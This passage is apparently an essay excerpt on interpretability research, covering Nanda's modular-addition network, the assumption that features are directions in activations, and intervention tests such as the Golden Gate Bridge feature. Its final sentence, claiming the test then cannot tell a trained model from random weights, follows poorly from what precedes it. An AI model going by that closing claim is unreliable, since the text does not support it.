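The assumptions about representation have to be more precise. Nanda could read his network's weights because modular addition gave him a reason to look for waves. Nobody has a comparable theory for most of what language models do, so researchers assume that features correspond to directions in the network's activity and test what they find by intervening on the network. This assumption has worked well enough to find features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Without it or a replacement, that test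 can no longer distinguish a trained model from one with random weights.
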